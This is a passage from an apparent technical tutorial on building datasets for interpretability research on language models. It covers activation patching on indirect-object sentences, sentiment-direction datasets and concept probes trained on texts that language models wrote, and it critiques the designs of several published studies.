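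Drawing names at random prevents the model's preference for particular names from explaining the result. The names, frames and orders alone allow 100 × 99 × 15 × 2 = 297,000 sentences. Using several frames keeps the result from depending on one wording, but averaging over them assumes that the model uses the same circuit for each. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) disputes this assumption, which a later section examines.

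In every sentence, the right answer still occurs once and the wrong answer twice. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small uses this pattern. It finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, so that the right answer also occurs twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of sentences, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The model therefore uses a narrower method than working out who receives the drink, and the original dataset could not have revealed the difference.

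The researchers also needed a way to remove a component from the model. Setting its output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value, so they replaced the output with its average over a reference distribution. Averaging over ordinary indirect object sentences would remove the information about which name is repeated but keep the information that one is, because every such sentence repeats a name. Their reference sentences therefore contain three unrelated names, none of them repeated, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These sentences keep the same grammar but have no single right answer. The researchers averaged within each frame, because a position that holds a verb in one frame may hold a noun in another.

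"Interpretability in the Wild" used these data to identify a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal where the name first occurred. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output. With all heads outside the circuit replaced by their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is incomplete.

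### How the second input determines what patching finds

Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two inputs, as the earlier Colosseum example illustrates. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several choices of second input to pair with "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the names to "Alice and Bob … Alice" can reveal components that represent which names occur, but not components that track only the position where the repeated name first appears, because that name comes first in both sentences.

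Changing the order of the names instead gives "Mary and John … John". The right answer is still "Mary", but the repeated name now comes second in the opening. This contrast can reveal components that track position, but not those that represent only which name is repeated. Because the right answer is the same in both sentences, the two unpatched runs have similar logit differences, and the normalised effect is of little use. The researcher can copy activations from the reordered sentence into the original run and measure how far the logit difference falls.

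Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads, taking the heads' outputs from six kinds of sentence. The table illustrates each kind with the sentence above and gives the average logit difference in favour of the original answer.

| Source of the activations | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | original | original | 3.55 |
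| Alice and Bob … Alice | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … Mary | the other name | original | 1.77 |
| Mary and John … John | original | changed | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Alice | unrelated | changed | −1.96 |
| John and Mary … Mary | the other name | changed | −3.16 |

Position has a larger effect than name. Wang and colleagues approximate the results by 2.31P + 0.99N. P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the changed one, while N is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. For "Alice and Bob … Alice", the formula gives 2.31, and the measured value is 2.45. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

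The contrast mattered even more for the heads that supply the position signal. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position had changed, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, it was less than 8% as large. A researcher who had changed only the names would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

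The choice of which name to replace also affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the two opening names with random ones and left the later "John" alone, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. They recommend trying several replacements when the task allows it.

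Some second inputs also make certain metrics unusable. When the second input contained three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Some heads normally lower that probability, but because it was already near zero, Zhang and Nanda could not detect these heads by probability, though they could by logit difference.

The comparison text also has to share the task's format. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used multiple-choice prompts to look for features specific to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The search failed when the comparison prompts were ordinary web or encyclopaedia text, because features that respond to the multiple-choice format also distinguished the two sets. On another task, where the target property was in the input text itself, unrelated comparison text led to an almost entirely different set of connections but similar steering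 behaviour.

Different second inputs can lead to similar conclusions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering repeated segments in protein sequences for the model ESM-3. The choice of alteration affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism identified. However, all four alterations targeted the same property, whereas changing names and changing their order test different properties. Researchers comparing methods can fix the second input in advance, as the *MIB* benchmark does, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

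Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the input for exploration, because these help identify what each component tracks. To check a proposed circuit, they recommend second inputs that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use. The researcher then copies corrupted activations into all components outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives.

### Noise or another word

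A researcher can also corrupt a sentence without writing a second one, by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent the tokens. This leaves the sentence's length unchanged. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing a word. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, and patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but that peak was barely visible under replacement. Across several choices of how many layers to patch together, the peak was two to five times as high under noise. Earlier work had used noise to argue that models recall facts in their early and middle layers, and the evidence for that claim looks much weaker under replacement.

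Results on the indirect object sentences suggest a reason. On clean sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a replacement, they worked as before, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the clean output of the S-inhibition heads produced a normalised effect of 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although it helps to detect the repeated name.

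Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, though they call their evidence tentative. They do not claim that results from noise are illusory, or that noise always exaggerates, since replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction in GPT-J. On the task about the years of a war, the two methods found mostly different heads, and the replacement results agreed better with earlier studies. They recommend replacement whenever a suitable word exists and noise otherwise. Their largest model had six billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the comparison applies to current models.

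### Turning linguistic test suites into templates

Researchers can sometimes adapt existing datasets instead of writing frames from scratch. Linguists have built many sets of minimally different sentences to test language models on grammar. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) converted one collection, SyntaxGym, into templates for patching.

A SyntaxGym item on subject-verb agreement has four versions. "The author near the senators is good" and "The authors near the senator are good" are grammatical, and swapping their verbs makes the other two, which are ungrammatical. The original test checks whether the model gives the right verb a higher probability. Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical versions, to study how the model matches the verb to a singular or plural subject.

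But those two versions differ in both nouns. "Senators" goes with "is" and "senator" with "are", so the second noun's number predicts the verb as reliably as the subject's does. Arora and colleagues therefore held the second noun constant. "The author near the senators" takes "is" and "The authors near the senators" takes "are", so only the subject can explain the change in verb.

SyntaxGym suites contain fewer than 50 items, too few to train and test interpretability methods. The items in a suite share a sequence of regions, such as subject, preposition and second noun, so Arora and colleagues treated each region as a slot and combined fillers from different items. To generate a pair, their program draws two different types, in this case singular and plural, and then a subject and a verb of the right type for each sentence. For each remaining region, it draws one filler and uses it in both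 sentences. They removed by hand any fillers that would have made the grammar doubtful.

CausalGym takes 28 tasks from SyntaxGym's 33 suites and adds one new task. Each task has 400 pairs for training and 100 others for testing. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the average accuracy of the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on identical data, rose from 62% for the smallest to 89% for the one with 6.9 billion parameters.

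Two fillers for the same region can differ in length, so the pairs match region by region rather than token by token. Arora and colleagues patch at the last token of each region, which is sensible in a left-to-right model because only that token's activation can contain information about the whole region.

### Sentences of unequal length

Fixed frames work well for swapping one word for another, but much less well for changes that add or remove words. "The film was not good" has one more token than "The film was good", so every word after "was" moves by one position. Adding "very" to the shorter sentence restores the alignment, but the pair then contrasts "very" with "not", so a component that responds to emphasis could look like one that handles negation. Active and passive versions of a sentence, names of several tokens, and opinions that take more or fewer words to express than their opposites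 cause similar problems.

Many researchers leave such cases out. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from damaged prompts, but patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because deletions and insertions change the token count. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses only second inputs that preserve length in all four of its tasks. This restriction can shrink a dataset. *What's in a Name?* (2026) combined real drug names with versions that contain invented material. It required all four versions of a prompt to have equal token counts, and the real and fully invented versions to differ measurably in their effect, which left only 168 sets. The remaining items may also be unrepresentative, since words that split into tokens in the same way are likely to be similar in other respects.

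Padding is a simple alternative. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) divides its prompts into segments and adds padding tokens to the left of the shorter segment until the lengths match. The paper warns that this can change the model's answer, and discards examples whose logit difference exceeds 5 in either direction after padding.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) leaves the prompts unchanged and maps token positions from one to the other, using section headings and other fixed markers as anchors and interpolating between them. If a section runs from token 10 to token 14 in one prompt and from token 20 to token 28 in the other, token 12 maps to token 24, since both are halfway through. An activation transferred this way stays within the right section but may land on a word with a different role.

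A more systematic approach is to label the parts of each sentence. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) note in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic searches often avoid alignment problems by adding up a connection's effects over all positions. If a connection has an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another, the sum is zero and the search discards it. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues tested for cancellation on the indirect object sentences in GPT-2 Small by comparing rankings with and without it. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, while rankings by one method on different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%.

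Their solution is a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that covers the whole sentence. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span is "war". In another sentence, the subject span could be "Black Plague", which is longer but has the same role. The method computes effects at individual tokens, adds them up within each span, and averages the totals over the dataset. On three tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

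Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them. Its schemas worked better when they gave it information about which tokens most influenced the studied model. It then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human schema did, instead of putting all four into one span. Circuits found using the schemas written with this information were about as faithful to the model as those found using human schemas, and sometimes more so.

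Schemas require the same spans in the same order in every example, so a schema with one span for the answer and another for the repeated name cannot cover both name orders in the indirect object data. Schemas also align different examples with each other, but not the two members of a pair. Because the method subtracts activations position by position within each pair, the second sentence can replace words one for one but cannot add a word, as in "good" and "not good". For its gender bias task, where several sentences could have served as the second input, the paper replaced activations with averages over the dataset instead of using a paired sentence.

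## A sentiment dataset from word list to test set

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used templates to look for a sentiment direction. They published every word they put into the templates, so readers can check the design word by word.

Tigges and colleagues built their main dataset, ToyMovieReview, from a single template: "I thought this movie was [ADJECTIVE], I [VERB] it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive, as in "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, as in "horrible" and "hated". They used 55 adjectives to find the sentiment direction and kept 30 others for testing, with eight verbs. They scored the model's answer by the average logit of five positive words ("great", "amazing", "awesome", "good", "perfect") minus the average logit of five negative ones ("terrible",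 "awful", "bad", "horrible", "disgusting"). Averaging over several words makes the score depend less on the logit of any one word.

Each of these reviews contains only one sentiment, so a model can complete them by detecting any positive or negative word. The second dataset, ToyMoodStory, is harder. In one of its stories, Carl "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while Jack loves parties and joins in. Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The score is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous".

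Every story contains one person who loves parties and one who hates them, so the presence of "loves" doesn't reveal the answer. The last sentence names the first person in half the stories and the second in the other half. If the party lover also comes first in half of each group, neither the order of the verbs nor the place of the queried name predicts the answer. The model has to connect a feeling with a name, and Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this.

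The 13 names allow 13 × 12 = 156 ordered pairs, and four versions of each pair make 624 stories. When using them all would have taken too much compute, Tigges and colleagues used only the first 16 stories. If their program lists the combinations in order, those 16 probably share an opening name, so a random sample balanced across the four versions would have been safer.

### What the toy sentences showed

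Tigges and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the adjective and used five methods to find a sentiment direction in it. The first two, the difference of averages and the weights of a linear probe, here fitted by logistic regression, also appeared in the film example. The next two don't use the labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's, while principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

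The methods found similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the similarity between the methods' directions ranged from 0.73 (DAS and K-means) to 0.99 (difference of averages and logistic regression). A random direction's similarity to any of them never exceeded 0.03.

Because all five methods used the same adjectives, their agreement rules out a quirk of one method but not a confounder in the word list. For example, if the positive adjectives were also more common than the negative ones, every method could pick up word frequency instead of sentiment, and the five directions would still agree.

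Tests on other text are more informative. Tigges and colleagues took words from web pages that had extreme values along each direction and had GPT-4 label them positive, neutral or negative. The direction's sign matched the label for 78% of the words with K-means and 89% with logistic regression, though people only briefly checked GPT-4's labels. They also wrote 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it", where the value at "doubt" changes from negative to positive in later layers. Between the first and tenth layers, the value changed sign in 78% of the examples for PCA and in all of them for logistic regression. The training adjectives involved no negation, and a direction that tracked only a word's frequency or spelling would be unlikely to behave this way.

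Transfer to adverbs varied by layer. The test sentences had the form "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very". In GPT-2 Medium, the K-means clusters from the adjectives separated positive from negative adverbs with 94.7% accuracy at layer 11, but only 52.6% at layer 22 and about 50% in most of the first eight layers. In GPT-2 Small, the best layer reached 84.2%. Held-out adjectives and verbs scored above 80% at almost every layer of both models. Reporting only the best layer for adverbs would therefore overstate how general the direction is, unless the researcher had chosen that layer on other data.

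For the film reviews, Tigges and colleagues identified a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Later heads at the end of the prompt read the sentiment both from that word and directly from the adjective and verb, and raise the score of the right answers. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb reversed the model's answer in 97% of cases. Patching it along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3%, so the direction carries much, but not all, of the information the circuit uses.

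The mood stories showed the same pattern at commas. Tigges and colleagues changed the preference from "loves" to "hates" and patched the activations that attention heads read from that phrase, while keeping the attention each position received fixed. Patching the phrase with its comma reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas by 37%. The model had apparently stored about half of the usable information at the comma, a pattern they call the summarization motif.

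They then added irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycle rides after each preference. With no added text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them. With 22 added tokens, the ratio was 1.15. The added text increases both the distance to the question and the length of the story, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Placing the same sentences before the preferences would lengthen the story by the same amount without increasing the distance.

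### From toy reviews to real ones

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, with human sentiment labels for every phrase. Tigges and colleagues took phrases from its test portion, dropped the 17% that Pythia-1.4b misclassified, and formed 460 pairs with opposite sentiment and equal token counts. They appended "Review Sentiment:" to each phrase and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". Then they patched each pair, replacing only the part of the activation that lies along the toy direction. The table gives the share of answers this reversed at each method's best layer.

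| Method | Toy reviews | Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The percentages in the toy column are less precise than they appear. They are all multiples of 1/22 (72.7% is 16/22), so the test probably used 22 prompts, fewer than the 30 held-out adjectives. The results for K-means and the difference of averages differ by only two prompts. A method that reverses 90% of such prompts in the long run would reverse all 22 about one time in ten.

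The treebank column is based on 460 pairs, so the gap between DAS and the other methods there is far too large to be chance. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to change the model's answer, which is also what the test measures. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit, and it did so in their own results when they let it use three dimensions instead of one. The extra dimensions fitted something specific to the template, so the effect on the toy logit difference hardly changed (110.2% against 109.8%), but treebank reversals fell from 53.5% to 39.4%.

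Part of the fall from 100% to 53.5% may be unrelated to the direction. The treebank test changes the question and the answer words as well as the text. Its paired phrases have the same length but not the same structure, so the decisive word may be third in one phrase and sixth in the other. To separate these causes, a researcher could put toy reviews before "Review Sentiment:" and treebank phrases before "Overall, the movie was", then compare all four combinations of text and ending.

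The comma result also held on the treebank. Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction at every token and layer cut accuracy to 62%, while removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%. Since guessing would score 50%, these are losses of 76% and 36% of the accuracy above chance. Removing random directions from all tokens changed the results by less than 1%. A further control would be to remove the sentiment direction at an equal number of other neutral words, such as "the", because any word that follows an opinion may carry some of its sentiment.

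### Checking the word lists

Several features of the published lists could affect these results, some more than others.

The training list has 31 positive and 24 negative adjectives, although the paper elsewhere mentions 30 of each. The imbalance probably matters little, because always answering "positive" would be right for only 56% of the training adjectives, far below the reported accuracies, and the difference of averages gives each class equal weight. To check, a researcher could repeatedly draw 24 of the 31 positive adjectives, refit the direction and measure how much it changes.

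The dataset has five positive verbs and three negative ones. The verbs can't have affected the direction, because the model processes text from left to right and the adjective comes first. They could affect the circuit, since an effect at the negative verb may come mostly from one word, such as "hated". A more serious limitation is that the adjective and the verb always agree, so the dataset alone can't show how the model weighs them against each other. Prompts without a verb, or with a conflict such as "I thought this movie was dull, I loved it", would show this.

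All ten answer words are also training adjectives. After "I thought this movie was great", a model can answer "great" by repeating a word from the prompt, without using sentiment. None of the ten is in the test list, so repetition can't explain the reversals on held-out adjectives. But it could contribute to a circuit found with the training adjectives, and DAS could rely on it during training. Comparing the patching effects for these ten adjectives and the other 45 would show whether repetition has these effects.

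Almost all the words with negative prefixes are on the negative side of the dataset. "Unpleasant", "inadequate", "disgusting", "disastrous" and "disappointing" are in the negative training list, and "disliked" is among the negative verbs. The only positive word with a negative prefix is "incredible". If each adjective is a single token, the model doesn't receive the prefix separately, though similar spelling can still make two tokens' vectors similar. A researcher could refit the direction without those five negative adjectives and check whether neutral words such as "distance" and "display" get negative values.

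Some adjectives, such as "tragic", "depressing" and "cheerful", describe a film's mood more than its quality. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) argues that "sentiment" mixes emotional valence (how pleasant a feeling is) with opinion. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) found that emotion directions captured 67% and 63% of the sentiment direction in two small models, so the toy direction may represent pleasantness as well as approval. In "I thought this movie was tragic, I loved it", the mood is unpleasant but the opinion is positive, so the value at the second "movie" would show which one the direction follows.

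The test lists put "modern" among the positive adjectives and "ancient" among the negative ones, although both describe age. A direction that represents sentiment perfectly could therefore score lower on these two words than one that reflects a link between newness and quality, which would classify both correctly. With only 22 prompts, each word accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. Reporting the result with and without them, and checking where "recent" and "antique" fall along the direction, would be enough.

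### A corrected design

Without the ten answer words, two age words and three mood words named above, the published lists contain 40 positive and 30 negative adjectives. A researcher can choose 16 of each for training and 8 of each for testing. She can use the spare words to replace any that her model's tokenizer splits and to match the two classes for frequency and strength. The lists also provide three pairs of opposite verbs: "loved" and "hated", "liked" and "disliked", and "admired" and "despised".

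In ToyMovieReview, the sentiment of the review always matches that of its adjective, so a detector of positive words and a representation of the reviewer's opinion would give the same results. Replacing words doesn't solve this problem. Negation can distinguish the two, but "not" adds a token. Frames such as "The acting was always superb. Overall, it was" and "The acting was never superb. Overall, it was" have opposite sentiments but the same number of words.

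The design below crosses four variables with two values each, giving 16 cells: the sentiment of the adjective, whether the adverb reverses it, the pair of adverbs ("always" and "never", or "truly" and "hardly"), and the subject ("acting" or "food"). Each adjective appears once in all eight combinations of adverb and subject, so every cell has 16 training prompts and 8 test prompts. Each row of the table gives the total for four cells.

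| Adjective | Adverb | Example | Verdict | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | always, truly | The acting was always superb | positive | 64 | 32 |
| Positive | never, hardly | The acting was never superb | negative | 64 | 32 |
| Negative | always, truly | The acting was always dreadful | negative | 64 | 32 |
| Negative | never, hardly | The acting was never dreadful | positive | 64 | 32 |

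Every adjective, adverb and subject now occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so no single word predicts a review's sentiment. "Truly" and "hardly" also differ in emphasis, and "always" and "never" also differ in frequency, but a result that holds for both pairs can't come from only one of these differences. The adverb comes before the adjective, so the activation at the adjective can contain the combined meaning of the two words.

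The researcher can label the same prompts by the adjective's sentiment to get a direction for word sentiment, or by the verdict to get a direction for the opinion expressed. The two directions might be nearly the same in early layers and separate later, a pattern she could not have found with ToyMovieReview.

Changing "always" to "never" or "truly" to "hardly" gives 128 training pairs for patching, each differing in one word. Pairing each positive adjective with a negative one, with everything else the same, gives another 128. She has to check each pair's token counts, as with any template.

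"Never dreadful" is weaker praise than "always superb", so the researcher should have people rate the strength of the verdicts and account for the ratings when comparing rows. Some models will also fail on the reversed reviews. If a model gets a prompt wrong, she should drop all eight prompts that use that adjective, because dropping only the failed ones would bring back the link between adjective and verdict. If a model fails on most of the reversed rows, she can keep the other two rows and claim only to have studied the sentiment of words.

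The 128 test prompts contain only 16 different adjectives, and prompts that share an adjective are not independent. If the direction fails on every prompt with one of the adjectives, accuracy drops by 6.25 points. Adding adjectives would improve the precision of the estimate much more than adding subjects or frames. The verbs, the adverbs from the traveller sentences and the treebank phrases can then serve as transfer tests, with the layer chosen beforehand.

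### Pairs that change the context

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) used a much larger set of templates to study how context changes a word's sentiment. The set has 8,000 sentence pairs. Some add or remove negation, as in "nice" and "not nice". Others change the domain, as in "horror movie was haunting", which is praise, and "romantic comedy was haunting", which is not. Other pairs cover sarcasm, double negation, intensity and conditional statements.

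Hatua patched GPT-2 Small layer by layer and measured the change in the output of a linear probe on the model's final layer, which classified sentiment with 95% accuracy on held-out data. For swaps of single sentiment words, patching had the most effect in the first four layers. In the contextual experiments, the last four layers accounted for 46% of the total effect and the first four for 15%. The last three layers were the most important for 13 of the 15 kinds of pair. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects sentiment words early and then handles most kinds of context through one shared mechanism in its late layers.

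The measure alone could produce this pattern. If the probe reads the last token of the sentence and the researcher patches the residual stream there, a patch after the last layer replaces the probe's entire input, so the probe gives the same score it gave the other sentence. After the first layer, the last token has received little information from earlier words, so the patch changes little. The effect therefore rises towards the last layer for any pair whose decisive word comes before the last token, whether the pair involves negation, sarcasm or neither.

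Patching at the sentiment word itself produces the opposite profile, with a large effect in early layers that shrinks once attention has moved the information to other positions. Hatua describes patching at the target word in the single-word experiments and layer-by-layer replacement in the contextual ones. If the contextual patches were at the last token, or at all tokens through components that write to the last token, the results could show an early stage and a late stage even in a model with no separate mechanism for context.

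Two of Hatua's "contextual" kinds only swap one sentiment word for another, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", so they involve no more context than the pairs in the first experiment. Yet the effect was strongest in the first layer in that experiment and in the last layer here. The change of measurement is a more likely cause of this difference than a change in how the model processes the words.

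Unequal length is probably a smaller problem, since one-word swaps also show the late effect. But it makes the negation results hard to interpret, because the words after the extra "not" no longer line up with those in the other sentence, and an effect in an early layer may come from that mismatch.

Some pairs also fail to isolate the phenomenon they are labelled with. The sarcasm example changes "Perfect, amazing weather" to "Perfect, decent weather", which only changes the strength of a word, and nothing in either sentence shows that the speaker is being sarcastic. A better pair keeps the evaluative words and changes the situation, as in "The flight was cancelled. Great" and "The flight was early. Great". The domain pairs do this, and they were the clearest exception to the late pattern, with the strongest effect at layer 2. Before relying on that exception, a researcher should check that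 the probe gives the two members clearly different scores, because a peak in the difference between them means little if "haunting" scores the same in both.

The paper's counts also need checking. It describes 14 kinds of pair but reports results for 15, puts conditional statements in both the early and the late group, and gives 8 of 15 as 57% instead of 53%.

Replacing the probe with a logit difference would connect the result to the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't remove the rise towards the last layer, because the logits also depend on the last token's final activation. The researcher needs to patch each position separately and include pairs that swap only a sentiment word. If the model has a mechanism for context, the results for those pairs should then differ from the results for pairs such as "always superb" and "never superb".

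### Rewritten reviews

Templates give exact control, but they produce sentences that nobody would write in a real review. Another approach is to have people edit real reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, took about 2,400 film reviews and asked crowd workers to reverse each verdict while keeping the text coherent and changing no more than necessary. The film, the writer's style and most of the wording stay the same, but the sentence lengths and the positions of the decisive words change.

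CEBaB, by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), varies the opinions within a review separately. Editors changed what short restaurant reviews said about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and left the others alone, turning about 2,300 originals into about 15,000 texts. Readers rated each aspect and the review as a whole. A researcher can therefore test whether a probe for sentiment about the service responds when only the opinion of the food gets worse. The film edits don't allow this test because they reverse the whole verdict.

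An edit can change the number of tokens, so both collections suit probes and comparisons of model outputs better than position-by-position patching. Human editing also doesn't remove give-away words, as the earlier word statistics for edited film reviews showed.

A recent successor uses a language model to write the texts. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single direction fully captures sentiment. They started with 221 neutral events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and gave each a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones, such as formal and casual, and four for different audiences, such as specialists and children, giving 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. The two texts in each pair share the same event and the same tone or audience but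 differ in outcome.

For each pair, Du and colleagues subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive text's. They averaged these differences over the training events to get a shared sentiment direction, then compared it with averages over held-out events. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the median cosine similarity was between 0.953 and 0.975. But the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual pair's difference.

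These two results are compatible because a direction can be almost perfectly stable on average and still describe only a small part of how two texts differ. If every pair's difference has one unit along the shared direction and two units in a direction specific to that pair, the shared part makes up 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the squared length. If we then average over 33 unrelated events, the number Du and colleagues held out, the specific part shrinks to about 2 / √33 = 0.35 units, and the average difference has a cosine similarity of 1 / √(1 + 0.35²) = 0.94 with the shared direction.

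The rest partly reflects tone and audience. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone of a held-out pair more accurately than with shuffled labels. Adding tone components during generation also changed Llama's style as intended in 92.8% of comparisons, and the outcome stayed positive or negative as requested in 150 of 152 texts. But some of the rest must come from the outcomes. In one pair, the restaurant tells everyone about the new time in one text and leaves them waiting in the other, so the texts differ in what happened as well as in how good it was.

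Du and colleagues' results also matter for claims about layers. When they averaged activations over all tokens, tone became easier to identify in later layers, but when they used only the last token, it was already identifiable in early to middle layers. The texts and models were the same, so the difference came entirely from which tokens' activations they used.

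## Datasets written by language models

Like Du and colleagues, many researchers now have a language model write their examples. Templates suit properties that a single word can express, such as sentiment, which "superb" and "dreadful" convey. Envy and ambition are harder to express in a template, because the obvious words to insert, such as "envious", state the property outright. A language model can write thousands of passages that convey envy through what happens in them, on any topics the researcher lists. The result then no longer depends on one sentence frame and a few dozen adjectives.

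The researcher also has less control over the wording, which can differ systematically between texts with and without the target behaviour. Suppose 60% of a model's ambitious texts mention a deadline, but only 10% of its other texts do. A classifier that labels texts as ambitious only when they mention a deadline would be right for 60% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 75% overall if the groups are the same size. Testing on new texts from the same model would not reveal that the classifier relies on deadlines, because those texts would have the same pattern.

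### Two texts from one borrowed sentence

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to limit such habits by making both texts in a pair imitate the same passage. They built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and trained linear probes to detect each concept.

They took passages of one to three consecutive sentences from English books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. GPT-4o filtered out passages that were incoherent, contained stray words or numbers, or did not centre on people, which left 30,000 frames. These frames have no slots, and the writer model imitates the whole passage. Researchers can reuse the frames for other concepts because nobody selected them for a particular one.

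Abdelwahab and colleagues then drafted a definition of each concept. GPT-4o generated examples without seeing the draft, and the researchers labelled the examples independently. When their labels relied on something the draft omitted, they added it. After two or three rounds, they had defined ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal, a result or higher status through effort, skill or courage.

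For each frame, one instance of GPT-4o wrote a text with the concept and another wrote one without it. The prompts required the frame's subject-verb order with a different meaning, and allowed slightly more or fewer words. They also set a context, such as sport, politics or social media, which changed every five examples. For ambition, the text without the concept had to be unrelated to ambition and could not show its opposite, because a probe could otherwise have separated the classes by detecting laziness.

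A writer model doesn't always follow its prompt, so GPT-4o also relabelled every text, using a separate prompt with the same definition. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised this second prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 texts. Final agreement was 98% for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for both investigation and democracy. For ambition and envy, the researchers first removed texts on which their four annotators disagreed or were unsure (37 of 397 for ambition). GPT-4o probably labels such borderline texts less accurately. The human labels for investigation and democracy came from one person.

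Finally, the researchers kept only pairs whose two texts had opposite labels. Dropping single texts would have left some sentence structures with only one label, and a probe could have learned those structures instead of the concept. They also dropped pairs in which either text named the concept, for instance with a word containing "ambit" or "aspir". This left 11,854 texts for ambition, 8,296 for investigation, 10,270 for democracy and 15,350 for envy.

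### Differences that remain within a pair

One printed pair for ambition starts from the frame "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. The text with ambition is "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently, and its partner is "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

Both texts are quotations about social media followers, and their lengths differ by only one word. Only the ambitious one contains a number and a period of time. Its speaker, Jake, has a man's name and "announces" his plan, while Sarah has a woman's name and "posts" her message. The grammar also differs, because Jake describes what he will do, while the speaker in the frame and in Sarah's text wants other people to do something.

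A difference between paired texts helps a probe only if it usually goes the same way across the dataset, and one pair isn't enough to establish that. Differences in names probably balance out over thousands of pairs. Numerical goals may not, since another ambitious text printed in the paper mentions a milestone of 100,000 followers. Topic may not be fully controlled either. In two of the five ambition pairs in the paper's appendix, the ambitious text is about a start-up, while its partner is about family albums or a visitor to a gallery.

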